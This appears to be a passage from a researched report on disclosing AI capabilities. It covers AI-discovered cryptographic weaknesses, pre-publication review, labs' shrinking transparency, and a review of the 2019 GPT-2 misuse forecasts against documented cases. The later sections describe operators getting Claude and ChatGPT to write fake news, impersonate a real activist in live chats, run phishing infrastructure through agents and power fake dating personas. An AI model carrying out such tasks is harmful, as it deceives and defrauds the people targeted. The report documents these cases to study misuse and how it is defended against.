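| Does an effective repair exist? | Usually a patch, often within weeks, that removes the flaw completely | Detectors and public warnings, which reduce the harm but do not remove it |
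| How does the repair reach people? | Often through automatic updates | Each platform has to adopt a detector, and millions of readers have to change their habits |

Publishing a software flaw mostly helps defenders, at least once the vendor has had time to write a patch, but it helps attackers more while the flaw is still waiting to be fixed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that language models now find so many bugs that people struggle to check and repair them in time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing tries to ease this problem by giving defenders early access to a model.

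Flaws in other fields are harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and office buildings use. The only complete remedy was to replace the system in each building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The problem is worse in nuclear engineering, because knowing how to enrich uranium helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone shelter from one.

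### Why AI research may be harder to defend against

Shevlane and Dafoe think that much AI research is more like the master keys than the browser, because the weaknesses it exposes are hard to fix. AI systems imitate things people do, so their misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals once used synthetic speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The trick worked because people recognise each other by voice, and they would lose something useful if they gave that habit up. Warning readers about machine-written text has a similar drawback, since people who learn to distrust what they read may also distrust what is true.

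Detectors are a weaker defence against AI-generated fakes than they seem. When the developers of GROVER, a fake-news generator, used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining articles were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same. Detecting synthetic voices might require monitoring private calls, and would sometimes interrupt genuine ones. Shevlane and Dafoe also note that the defenders in such cases are often companies like Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and would probably have worked out the relevant idea themselves. Publication then tells these companies little they didn't know, but may greatly help a small-time fraudster.

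From this they tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security on balance "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They didn't measure any of the factors, and others can weigh the same factors differently, as Zellers did in deciding to share GROVER. The argument is also weaker for AI systems that find software flaws, because defenders can still patch those flaws.

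One of their recommendations conflicts with judging a release by present capability. They advised researchers to consider the family of models likely to follow from a piece of work, not only the weaknesses of the current model. A test of GPT-2 alone would have shown that its text was hard to steer, but CTRL and GROVER reduced that weakness within months.

### HAWK, a flaw with somebody to tell

In 2026 AI models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and lets a computer check who sent it. This field has people who can respond to such findings. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, would break much of today's cryptography, so the American standards agency NIST has been choosing "post-quantum" replacements. It publishes the candidates so that outsiders can attack them before anyone relies on them.

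HAWK was one of these candidates. It is a digital signature scheme, the kind of method a browser uses to check that a website is genuine. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of conference slides, lists its advantages as speed and short, 555-byte signatures. In May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) included HAWK among the nine.

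A researcher at Anthropic then used Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public, to find a better attack on HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the researcher was not an expert in the relevant mathematics. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the full paper with working code, and the news went to NIST's public mailing list at the same time.

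Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells security assessments, describes what followed on the list. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers, who had already had weeks to study the attack in private, withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the first message. For one proposed version of HAWK, the attack reduced the estimated work of recovering a secret key by a factor of about four trillion, from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far beyond any computer. The code succeeded only against a smaller version that the designers had published for practice. The designers could have restored HAWK's strength with larger keys, but they decided it would then no longer compete with other schemes.

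This was responsible disclosure in its usual form, and publishing the details was useful. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, explains that models produce many results that look real but are wrong, and that anyone can check an attack that comes with working code. Another of Mythos's results couldn't be checked simply by running it, and two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it.

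HAWK was also an easy case. Nobody used the scheme to protect anything, so criminals gained nothing from the paper. Withholding it would not have kept the weakness hidden for long either, because another researcher had drafted a different, weaker attack on 17 July with the help of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model. Anthropic expected harder cases, and asked in the same publication how researchers should respond if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use.

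### The December statement

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted officials about "what to disclose and when". They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they had found the weaknesses, or exactly when.

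They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the findings had not compromised RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites and online banking.

HAWK's designers could withdraw their scheme with a message to a mailing list, but the cryptography in the December statement is already in use. Its weaknesses are mathematical, so its users have to replace it. Unlike with fake text, a solution is available, but installing the replacement everywhere takes years. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, an effective solution exists but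 is difficult to spread, so the problem partly resembles that of the master keys.

A good argument for withholding the details here is that users should move to the post-quantum standards whichever algorithm is weak. Naming the algorithm and publishing the method would add little to that advice and could help attackers a lot. HAWK's designers and reviewers, by contrast, needed the details to decide whether to repair the scheme or abandon it.

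Secrecy still hurts defenders. A bank with thousands of systems cannot tell which to replace first, and independent cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are. Official warnings did not settle how serious they were. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications and also breaks codes, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day it joined two other federal bodies in a statement that found no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to judge the danger, while the price of bitcoin plunged.

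The NSA is also an unusual party to notify, because it breaks codes and could use an undisclosed weakness, whereas a browser company mainly wants to fix a flaw. The Rupture Brief warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming private to two labs and the officials they consult. A publication deadline would limit that, but the labs announced none. This part of EFF's objection to GPT-2 therefore applies again, although there are now people to notify and a repair for them to install. Choosing a date would be difficult because some organisations will be slow to replace their systems, and publication would expose them.

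The details may not stay secret anyway. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google had also told officials about faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics, though to a lesser extent. VandeHei adds that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, rich states are the attackers best placed to exploit the details and the most likely to rediscover them. They can also infer from the announcement that the search is worth the money.

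When a model discovers a weakness, withholding the paper achieves little if customers can ask the same model to look for it. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In 2019 OpenAI could decide whether to publish its research paper separately from whether to release GPT-2, because the model could not write the paper itself.

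### The reported request for a pause

If a lab withholds a result, someone can still steal it. According to Faisal's summary of a *New York Times* report based on unnamed sources, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also reported that the Trump administration had asked labs to pause this work, that it was unclear whether all of them did, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the research.

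The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. The NSA has since disputed accounts of its role in a reported request for a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (8 December 2026).

The risk of theft is the best reason for a pause. If a spy copies an unpublished result, attackers have the details and defenders do not, which is worse for security than publishing it. A lab that never makes the discovery has no result to steal.

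The MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser supports responsible disclosure and closer coordination between labs, security agencies and cryptographers, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and respond, but she opposes slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that modern cryptography is strong largely because people have spent decades attacking it in the open, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

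Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an interest in continuing their research, cited the article in their statement the next day.

The point about adversaries shows that a pause would not make old cryptography safe. Theft remains a concern, because a rival that is a year behind could catch up by stealing a result. The labs respond that they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

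A stronger reason to continue is that someone has to test the replacements for current public-key cryptography. The US government is urging organisations to move to post-quantum standards, but *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* warns that too few people have studied the problems behind public-key cryptography, especially the newer ones, to rule out better attacks. AI exposed the weakness in HAWK before anyone depended on the scheme. On 30 November Anthropic published further AI-assisted results, unrelated to the December weaknesses, about the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Goldwasser judged that the attack would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use.

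A pause on all such research would stop these checks while governments and companies are committing to the new standards. A pause on research into only the older algorithms would harm defenders less, since they already know they need to replace those algorithms.

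## Review of research before publication, and what papers stopped reporting

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted officials about their cryptographic results, but they had no standing procedure for deciding what to withhold. Since 2019, some researchers have proposed such a procedure for AI research in general, known as pre-publication review. Authors, their employers or a conference would judge the likely harms of a work before it came out. Reviewers have to rely on forecasts because they usually have no record of how anyone has used the work.

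### Five questions for a new norm

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) tried to work out what people disagreed about after GPT-2 divided the field. Some worried most about misuse, and others about a few rich labs gaining control of the technology if research became secret. People also disagreed about whether withholding a result achieves anything when another group may publish it anyway. Those who thought much more dangerous systems would soon arrive saw a reason to practise caution early. This argument had persuaded Connor Leahy to keep a copy of GPT-2 private.

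They then listed five questions that anyone proposing a new publication norm has to answer:

1. What options are there for releasing research?
2. Under what circumstances should researchers use each option?
3. What processes should govern the choice?
4. Who should be involved in making it?
5. Who or what should manage and fund all of this?

Researchers can choose what to release, when, and to whom. Even in 2019, few labs always chose the most open option, since they often left out data or code for practical and commercial reasons. In biology, specialist organisations classify microorganisms by risk, and in computer security, established bodies handle the disclosure of software flaws. AI had no equivalent. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that creating one could stop labs from using the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy, a danger that Brundage and colleagues had raised in 2018.

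Google had published its own policy that year, which they quote. It generally sought to share its research, but first reviewed the risk of abuse, considering the scale of benefit and harm, how unusual the work was, and whether anything could reduce the danger. Under this policy, Google decides what its researchers can publish, and outsiders see only the papers it approves.

### What researchers said they wanted

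For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers from 16 September to 13 October 2019, when OpenAI had released every GPT-2 model except the largest. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

The survey defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work with "some chance of adverse impacts". The lead and senior authors had to take part, and the discussion had to last at least an hour and be able to affect decisions such as whether to publish part of the work. Respondents said whether machine-learning institutions should practise this, taking the burden into account. Of the 373 people asked, 20% strongly agreed, 39% somewhat agreed, about a third disagreed,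 and 6% didn't know.

In another question, each person rated how openly researchers should share three of seven parts of a study, on a scale from 0 to 5. A score of 3 meant that researchers "are encouraged to share", 4 that they need a very strong reason not to, and 5 that they must share every time.

| Part of a study | Mean, all respondents | Mean, academia | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 4.81 | 4.80 |
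| Results | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.65 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 4.47 | 4.53 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 4.35 | 4.06 |
| Code | 3.74 | 3.77 | 3.61 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 3.60 | 3.28 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 3.54 | 3.05 |

Of the respondents, 84% chose "must be shared every time" for the high-level description, but only 22% chose it for the trained model. So most would have allowed exceptions like the one OpenAI was making with GPT-2's weights, while expecting every paper to explain how its authors had built the model. The differences between academia and industry in the table were not statistically significant.

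Respondents gave opinions about what institutions should do, which may differ from what they would do with their own papers. The review that 59% supported was also mild. It consists of an hour's conversation among people who mostly want to publish, and authors can skip it if they see no chance of harm. The sample also leans towards universities, where 80% of respondents worked, compared with 68% of a sample of non-respondents. The results therefore provide little evidence about the few company labs that train the largest models.

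### The impact statements of 2020

In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer review should cover the negative effects of computing research. NeurIPS introduced a similar requirement for its 2020 conference, where every paper had to include a statement of its potential broader impact, both positive and negative. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them.

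*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the organisers gave conflicting signals about whether ethical concerns could get a paper rejected. One page promised that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, but the call for papers warned that a submission could be rejected on ethical grounds. Authors therefore couldn't be sure it was safe to report something worrying about their work.

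NeurIPS reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that their authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets. The conference published about 1,900 papers in total.

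Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, including a quarter of theory papers and 2% of application papers. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" appeared 3.6 times. This is a crude measure, because a sentence denying harm can use the same words as one admitting it.

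Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted their contents by theme. The most common theme was efficiency (30%), which authors often presented as good in itself without naming anyone who would benefit. Bias came up in 24% and privacy in 19%. Only 6% discussed effects on the media, which included fake news and deepfakes, although this kind of harm had started the argument in 2019. Some authors described a specific misuse, while others put a single caveat at the end, such as a remark that any reinforcement-learning method might have military uses. One group reasoned that its method only improved on existing ones and so was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology already available to all.

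A small survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, which Nanayakkara and colleagues summarise, helps explain why the statements were short. Most of the 50 researchers had submitted to NeurIPS that year, and a majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, which isn't far from the hour of discussion that the 2019 respondents had endorsed. The researchers tended to see the statement as a burden and were unsure how reviewers would assess it.

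These studies can't show whether the requirement prevented any harm, because a researcher who thought about the consequences and dropped the project would have left no statement to count. NeurIPS also has little power to keep research secret, since many authors post their papers online before review is finished. It can deny them prestige by rejecting a paper, but it can't withdraw what they have already posted.

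NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, after surveying authors and concluding that they wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The checklist is mostly about good scientific practice, but it includes a question on whether the authors discussed potential negative societal impacts. ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for language research, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one. At NeurIPS, ethics review is still a second round, mainly for papers that the programme committee has flagged, and acceptance depends only on the committee's main reviews, as NeurIPS (2026) repeated in its call for ethics reviewers.

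### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups, had meanwhile spent two years holding workshops on publication norms and studying how biosecurity and computer security handle risky findings. Some researchers told it that the consequences of their work were outside their remit. Others felt responsible but had no idea what to do about it. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations:

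- Researchers should report more in their papers, namely what the work contributes and why they did it, its likely consequences, and the computing power it took.
- Researchers should make it normal to discuss consequences with colleagues.
- Research leaders should review consequences early, while a project can still change.
- Research leaders should commend people who identify possible harms.
- Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review.
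- Conferences and journals should set up a separate process to judge whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands.

Partnership on AI's last two recommendations address an incentive problem at NeurIPS. If the same reviewer judges both how honestly a paper discusses risk and whether that risk is too great, candid authors do worse than evasive ones. Partnership on AI wanted ordinary reviewers to assess only how well authors had thought about harm, much as they check whether authors have read the earlier literature. A panel from several disciplines would judge the danger itself and look for ways to publish safely before refusing a paper, such as cutting some details or giving the code only to vetted people.

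Many statements were similar, since every paper on facial recognition could carry the same paragraph about surveillance. The white paper therefore also advised authors to write about the capability their own work adds and to cite others for the rest. The bigger the contribution, the more they should write. The consortium admitted that this might tempt authors to understate their contribution, but the temptation is probably weak in a field where careers depend on claiming a large one.

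Its more serious worries were that review could become box-ticking or give people false confidence that they had thought of everything, and that a published list of possible misuses might guide criminals. The consortium suggested exploring an advisory body like the American board that advises on risky biological research, but that board's record was unclear. It had once recommended redacting parts of some research, then changed its mind after receiving a revised manuscript, so nobody learned whether the scientists would have complied.

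Partnership on AI wanted papers to report how much computing power the research used, partly because that figure indicates what an attacker would need to train a similar model. Within two years, OpenAI had stopped reporting the figure for its best model.

### What the leading labs left out

In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but reported the model's size and roughly how it was trained. In March 2023 it let anyone pay to use GPT-4 on its servers, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It did describe test results at length and included a system card on the model's risks. OpenAI also said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing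 those two concerns against the scientific value of openness.

In an interview with The Verge that week, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said safety was not yet as important a reason as competition but would become more important as models grew more capable.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, long one of the field's most prolific publishers, had also tightened its vetting of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. The report drew on interviews with current and former researchers. One employee described a blocked paper that would have made Google's Gemini model look bad compared with its rivals. A person close to the company said that it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the new rules kept researchers from spending time on work that would not get approval. All of these sources were anonymous,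 so outsiders cannot tell how often the lab refused a paper or why.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score large AI companies on 100 indicators, each for whether the company discloses a particular fact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023.

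Part of that fall comes from changes in the 2025 edition, which introduced harder indicators and added four companies, two of which tied for the lowest score. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years also went down, Meta by 29 points and OpenAI by 14, and at least some of this decline came from companies disclosing less. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 the computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

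Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies, including Google and OpenAI, no points for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Most companies published evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. Readers can therefore learn more about what a leading model does than about how its developer made it, although most respondents in 2019 wanted every paper to include at least a high-level description of its methods.

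### Safety or competition

Partnership on AI noted in 2021 that a lab withholding details for good reasons is hard to tell from one protecting its intellectual property. The distinction is hardest to make for the kind of details that GPT-4's developers left out. Knowing a leading model's architecture helps only those who already have the chips and engineers to train one, mostly rival companies and some governments. A lab may omit such details because it sincerely believes that its rivals are careless and that secrecy is a safety measure, or only because it wants to stay ahead.

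Safety is a poor explanation when a company withholds information that no attacker could use. The Index's indicators include several such items, among them the water a training run consumed, the pay of the people who produced training data, and the terms on which a company licensed text. For training data, companies also have a legal reason for silence, distinct from safety and ordinary competition. Copyright holders are suing AI companies, and Anthropic has settled one such case for $1.5 billion, so a company that lists its sources may be helping the next claimant.

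DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta in the United States published the weights of their main models, but they scored about 30 points on average, below the mean for all 13 companies. Weights are far more useful to a criminal than a description of the training data, so a company that publishes its weights is not withholding that description to prevent misuse.

The highest scores are less useful as evidence because they fit both the commercial and the safety explanations. IBM, which got 95 points, and the next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which like to know what they are buying. But these companies' models are also weaker than the leading ones, so the companies would have less reason to withhold information for safety.

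Competition explains some decisions poorly. Publishing the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 in full would have brought Anthropic and OpenAI considerable scientific prestige, and the names of the affected algorithms are hardly product secrets. Fear of attacks is a more plausible reason for withholding this information. On the evidence so far, competition and legal exposure account for most of the decline in routine detail, and safety for a smaller number of specific decisions. Sutskever's 2023 ranking of the reasons supports this for GPT-4.

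Once anyone can download a model stronger than GPT-4, disclosing GPT-4's size and training method can hardly endanger the public, so continued silence about them would count against safety as the reason for withholding them. What labs tell people who are not their rivals is more ambiguous evidence. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that developers increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws encourage this. Private sharing keeps information from both criminals and competitors, so its growth is consistent with either safety or competition as the motive.

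The most direct evidence would be the labs' own records of which papers they delayed, for how long, and why. The review policy Google published in 2019 mentioned the risk of abuse but not rivals. A count of the papers its reviewers have since held back for each reason would show how closely they follow the policy.

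## How the misuse forecasts of 2019 turned out

Jack Clark, who had defended OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 as its policy director, reassessed that decision in 2024, after he had moved to Anthropic. In *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, he argued that OpenAI had named the right misuses but misjudged when they would come and how much they would matter. He thought people in AI policy were reasoning much as OpenAI had in 2019, and he concluded that such forecasts are weak grounds for restricting AI now.

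### Clark's argument

According to Clark, all four misuses on OpenAI's list (fake news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts, and spam and phishing) happened, mostly with much better models released years later. He tentatively suggested that the effects had been smaller than OpenAI feared, "at least so far". The most disruptive use he could name, mass-producing low-grade content to make money online, was not on OpenAI's list.

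He thought the forecasters got the timing wrong because they tended to imagine attackers like themselves. They had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, but few organisations have that much skill and money. Everyone else had to wait for a simple interface. Abuse of language models grew once ChatGPT and Claude provided one, just as abuse of synthetic images had grown once Stable Diffusion had easy front ends.

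Clark also thought OpenAI had run too few experiments. OpenAI warned about impersonation without testing whether GPT-2 could impersonate anyone, whereas the study of fake news articles had given that part of the discussion at least some basis in fact.

He also suspected that withholding the model had backfired. He thought other groups saw OpenAI break a norm and built and released models like CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and GROVER to prove it wrong. He guessed that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published GPT-2, but nobody can test that. The students who built OpenGPT-2 fit his suspicion, but GROVER's developers wanted to study detection, and several companies copied OpenAI's caution.

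Clark's last argument is about cost. A public estimate put GPT-2's training at about $50,000 in 2019, and Clark doubled it to $100,000 to be conservative. His "napkin math" put the same training at $250 in 2024, which he also doubled, to $500. The price had fallen 200-fold in five years, or almost threefold every year. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, gave an even lower price of around $20. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper this fast.

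At Clark's rate of decline in training costs, no lab could have kept a model like GPT-2 scarce for five years, but the case for OpenAI's actual delay of nine months is stronger. A $100,000 training run would still have cost about $45,000 when the delay ended.

Clark's lesson for policy was that "a little goes a long way". He preferred a few measures that would be useful in any future to a large bet on one particular future. He was wary of licences for AI developers, rules that make it harder to release open models, a worldwide halt to development, and new regulatory agencies, because he thought governments rarely give back power. He worked for a leading lab that such rules would bind. He still endorsed one recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor the spread of AI and measure its capabilities.

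It is hard to say how wrong the forecast was, because OpenAI never published a date or a scale for any of the four misuses. Clark has said that OpenAI saw them as "imminent", but he was speaking from memory. One case is also a small sample for judging forecasting in general. A lab that justifies a restriction with a prediction could at least write down when it expects the harm, how many people it would affect, and what would show that the prediction was wrong.

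### The first record, from GPT-3

OpenAI got its first good view of real misuse after June 2020, when it began offering GPT-3 through an API. It started with a small group of users, reviewed what customers planned to build, and capped how much text they could generate. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3.

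Many people misused GPT-3 in ways OpenAI had not expected, or had not expected to be so common. OpenAI had designed its rules and detection systems mainly for dangers that researchers had predicted, such as political disinformation and malicious software, but it then found people using GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies.

A mistaken forecast also led OpenAI to adopt a misguided safeguard. The company limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study of long texts later showed that the limit had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short comments posted to boost misleading material might be the greater risk.

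All this evidence came from OpenAI's own customers, so it could not show what people were doing with downloaded models, GPT-2 included.

### Misleading news articles

The newest reports show that people use language models to write fake news. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of made-up journalists. Claude often slanted real stories for a particular country, sometimes in opposite directions for different readers.

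Carelessness exposed the agency. On 11 September 2025, several of its supposedly independent newsrooms published nearly identical articles on the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The sites also shared hosting, which let investigators trace them to one account.

One person in a rural district of Bangladesh ran a much cheaper operation. Rotating through 29 Claude accounts, the operator wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" that requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The output was meant for livestreams aimed at villagers with limited literacy. OpenAI had imagined roughly this in 2019, although the operator needed a hosted model far better than GPT-2 and an audience that watches video.

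An Iran-based operation used seven invented authors to place almost 100 articles in publications around the world, and used ChatGPT to revise the English. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes one of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", a supposed freelance writer whose column warning Americans about the war with Iran appeared in a small Florida newspaper. OpenAI exposed the scheme in October 2026.

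### Impersonation

People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to learn his style. They then told the model it was this man and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, which GPT-2 could hardly have kept up. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to a model. The operators also used the impersonation to send an invented news headline to more than 30 people at once.

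Criminals impersonate institutions as well as people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, very likely in Cambodia, that targeted people who had lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers who could recover the money, and set up a copy of a website run by the FBI's internet crime unit. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages and make them sound like a lawyer's, but also to forge bar association membership cards.

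OpenAI knew about the victims' losses mainly from what the scammers typed, and could not verify the amounts. In this case, public warnings from the FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms confirmed that the scheme was real.

### Abusive and fake posts

The kind of posts that OpenAI worried about in 2019 are now a routine product. A Kenyan operator told Claude to write political posts in batches of 50 and make them look like spontaneous opinion, and used the same template to advertise shops. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build and run about a thousand fake accounts for influencing Malaysian elections, and marketed the network as "military-grade". Anthropic found the Istanbul company's network with its own detection systems but learned of the Kenyan operation from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned user returning.

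OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two more groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that posted about American technology policy. One group blamed data centres for rising electricity bills.

A larger Chinese effort shows how little a company can learn from its own service. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same person later used ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own computers. Their tactics included filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended and posing as American officials to frighten critics. If this person had edited the reports elsewhere, OpenAI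 would probably have seen only the refused request.

### Spam, phishing and fraud

The evidence of damage is strongest for phishing. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group whose methods match those of state espionage. The group's AI agents researched and registered web domains, set up the servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. A person stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and a related campaign copied email from at least eight. Google's and Microsoft's reports on AI-assisted phishing also suggest that it has done damage.

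Ordinary fraud has changed too. In 2025 OpenAI reported on scammers who used ChatGPT to write replies to Facebook posts about golf, hoping to start romances with American men in their forties, often ones who worked in medicine. By April 2026 a Chinese studio was running more than 20 dating apps where about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas and at least 25,000 people who had talked with them. The studio charged users to keep chatting and hired real people for the video calls that Claude could not make.

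The dating apps also show a limit of monitoring conversations. Their instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary roleplay service, and no single exchange revealed that users believed they were talking to a human. Automated checks of individual messages would have passed nearly all of them.

OpenAI paid particular attention to political influence in its early work on misuse, and none of the 2019 studies covered phishing. Putting political influence ahead of phishing now looks like a mistake, or at least phishing seems to have deserved its own experiment. This judgment is tentative, partly because stolen email and lost money are much easier to count than changed opinions.

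### How far the propaganda travelled

The companies compare influence operations using the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. An operation in Category One stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. Anthropic rated its cases as follows.

| Operation | What the operators made with Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts styled as grassroots opinion | One |
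| French agency's fake newsrooms | Articles for about 70 websites | Two |
| Election platform for Malaysia | Software for about 1,000 fake accounts, and a fake news site | Two |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Conversations in his style | Two |
| Livestreams in Bangladesh | At least 300 invented stories and 1,500 headlines | Three |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Campaign manuals, personas and propaganda in six languages | Three |
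| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Material for about 300 fake influencer accounts, and testimony for a UN session | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts and forged government documents | Four |

Most of this supports Clark's view that the effects have been modest. The French agency's thousands of articles drew almost no real readers. OpenAI likewise assigned Category One to one of the two Chinese groups that posted about American technology. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake think tank with a "sovereignty" index flattering to Russia. The think tank seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

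In October 2026, however, OpenAI rated two operations 4 and 5. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that these were the first operations the company had reported as high-impact. One was the Iranian scheme with the seven invented authors, and the other was a Russian campaign in Latin America built around a fake research centre.

It is unclear how much of that impact came from AI. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaks, but *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published material was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Central African operation got its high rating because it had a radio station, founded in 2017 by the Russian mercenary company Wagner.

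Distribution seems to matter more than text. In February 2026 OpenAI compared social media posts that one operation had generated in the same batch. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably mainly because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. The 2019 forecast focused on the falling cost of fake text and was right about it, but propagandists still have to find readers for what they generate.

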